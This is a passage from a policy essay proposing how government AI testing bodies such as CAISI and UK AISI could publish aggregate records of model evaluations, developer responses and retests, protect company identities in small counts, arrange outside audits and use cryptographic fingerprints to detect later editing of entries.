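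Some governments will keep individual results secret, but they could still publish totals. De Mooy argues that classification should protect specific technical findings, "not the existence, duration, or outcome" of the review. The yearly figures she proposes would be a good start, but publishing them twice a year would be more useful because developers replace their models so often. The suggestion to count requests and their results is an inference from the NTSB's practice.

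The summary would begin with the models. Suppose developers offered UK AISI 16 models in six months, and it tested 11 before release, two only afterwards, and three not at all because it had no staff for them. Suppose it also asked for three models that it did not get. It would then have tested 11 of 19 models before release, or 58%. Outsiders can't calculate a similar percentage from NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations because they don't know how many models CAISI wanted to test.

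Next would come the requests, divided by the seriousness of the weakness:

| Result | Serious | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Met in another way | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Partly met | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Declined | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Still open | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 18 | 24 |

Developers declined four of the 24 requests (17%), including three of the six serious ones. A government that wanted to look effective could publish only the overall percentage, or lower it by requesting many trivial changes.

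The summary should also count retests. Developers made 18 full or partial changes in this example. If UK AISI retested ten of them and found that three didn't work, the public would have evidence that seven did, and only the developers' word for the eight that weren't retested.

### When small numbers identify a company

Totals conceal individual companies less well when there are few companies. Suppose exactly one of five developers declined a request. An outsider with no other information would give each a 20% chance of being the one that declined. Developers that declined nothing have a strong incentive to say so. If three of them truthfully do, the chance for each of the other two rises to 50%, and a fourth announcement identifies the developer that declined.

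Competitors can infer more from the table than the public can, because they know their own figures. If the four refusals in the table came from two developers, a developer that refused once can work out that its rival refused three times.

Leaving a number blank may not protect the company it concerns. If UK AISI reported that 15 of the 24 requests concerned cyber abilities and eight concerned agents, but left the biology figure blank to protect a company, readers could subtract and find that there was one biology request. If only one developer's system card mentioned a government biology test, they could probably guess the company too. Running totals can also reveal which model was involved. If the count of serious weaknesses rises in a week when UK AISI is known to be testing a single model, readers can tell that the weaknesses were found in that model.

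Statistical offices face this problem when they publish figures about industries with few firms, and testing bodies could borrow their methods. UK AISI could withhold any breakdown in which a number covered fewer than three developers. A company that subtracted its own figure would then learn only the combined figure for the others. UK AISI could also combine biology and agents into one category with nine requests, or wait until it had a full year's results. It could publish running totals on fixed dates instead of updating them immediately.

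The testing body would not need these precautions for refusals it has already published under a developer's name. Officials might also use them too readily, citing a rule meant to protect one company in one cell of a table as a reason to publish no totals at all. They should publish the overall number of requests every time.

### Who keeps the record, and who checks it

CAISI and UK AISI would each have to keep their own records, because each holds its own findings and correspondence with developers. Publishing these records would not be unusual for NIST, CAISI's parent agency. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a scheme in which developers can submit models for testing on other organisations' data. NIST will post the results on a public website, and participants know this when they apply.

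Someone outside the testing body should check the record. When a developer withholds sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A government testing body could likewise show withheld details to an auditor and publish the auditor's statement. The obvious candidates are GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general in the United States and the National Audit Office in Britain. With only a few dozen requests every six months, an auditor could compare all of them with the developers' notes.

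Auditors may not have the expertise to judge the tests themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the American framework the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But the proposal also points out that they already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmarking, which might make them reluctant to criticise those agencies in public.

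One problem with private evaluators is that they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, as California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September 2026 California adopted laws to set standards for evaluators and create a registry of them. The proposed clearinghouse would go further by taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Some private evaluators still publish independently. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, says it has released its own reports on pre-release tests, including one on GPT-5.5.

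Other proposals would give CAISI more money and authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that CAISI lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. A security department could offer more expertise, but it would probably classify more of the results. Greater powers would help CAISI get models and answers from developers, but Congress would still have to require it to publish what it learns.

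UK AISI also has close ties to the people it advises. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. These connections probably help the institute's findings reach ministers, but they also make it more important that the auditor works for Parliament.

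### How the record could fail

Testers might keep their requests for changes informal so that none reaches the record. The best protection is to require developers to reply to every serious finding, whether or not anyone asked for a change. Testers would then gain nothing by calling a request a finding. They could still keep the finding itself out of the record, but an auditor might notice. For example, if a system card credited UK AISI with a discovery missing from the record, the auditor could ask why.

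Entries could also be too vague to check. "Aldermoor strengthened its safeguards" would be true after almost any change. A useful rule is that a retest must be able to prove the entry wrong, as it could with "The filter stopped the attack in 39 of 40 attempts."

Even a complete record would be much less useful if it were published late, as CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek were. The record could go online automatically on launch day unless a named official signed a statement giving the reason for a delay. De Mooy suggests notifying an inspector general or Congress when a report is missed, and keeping a public log of any extensions. If officials kept missing reports, the whole review would expire unless Congress renewed it. That penalty is risky because an official who disliked testing could end it by repeatedly failing to report.

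Political editing is harder to prevent. Officials could delete an awkward entry as easily as they deleted the announcement of CAISI's testing agreements. The testers could send a copy of each entry to the auditor on the day they sign it, before any other office sees it. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the entry, a short code calculated from its text. Changing even one word would change the code, so anyone could later check whether the published entry was the one the testers signed.

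Each field would need its own fingerprint, so that readers could check the public entries without seeing the secret ones. An outsider could easily guess a secret entry such as "declined" by calculating the fingerprint for that word and comparing the two. To prevent this, the testers would add a long random string to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and reveal the string when they published the entry.

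Readers can't tell from a fingerprint what officials persuaded the testers to leave out before signing. CAISI's leaders may find such pressure hard to resist after Collin Burns's abrupt removal.
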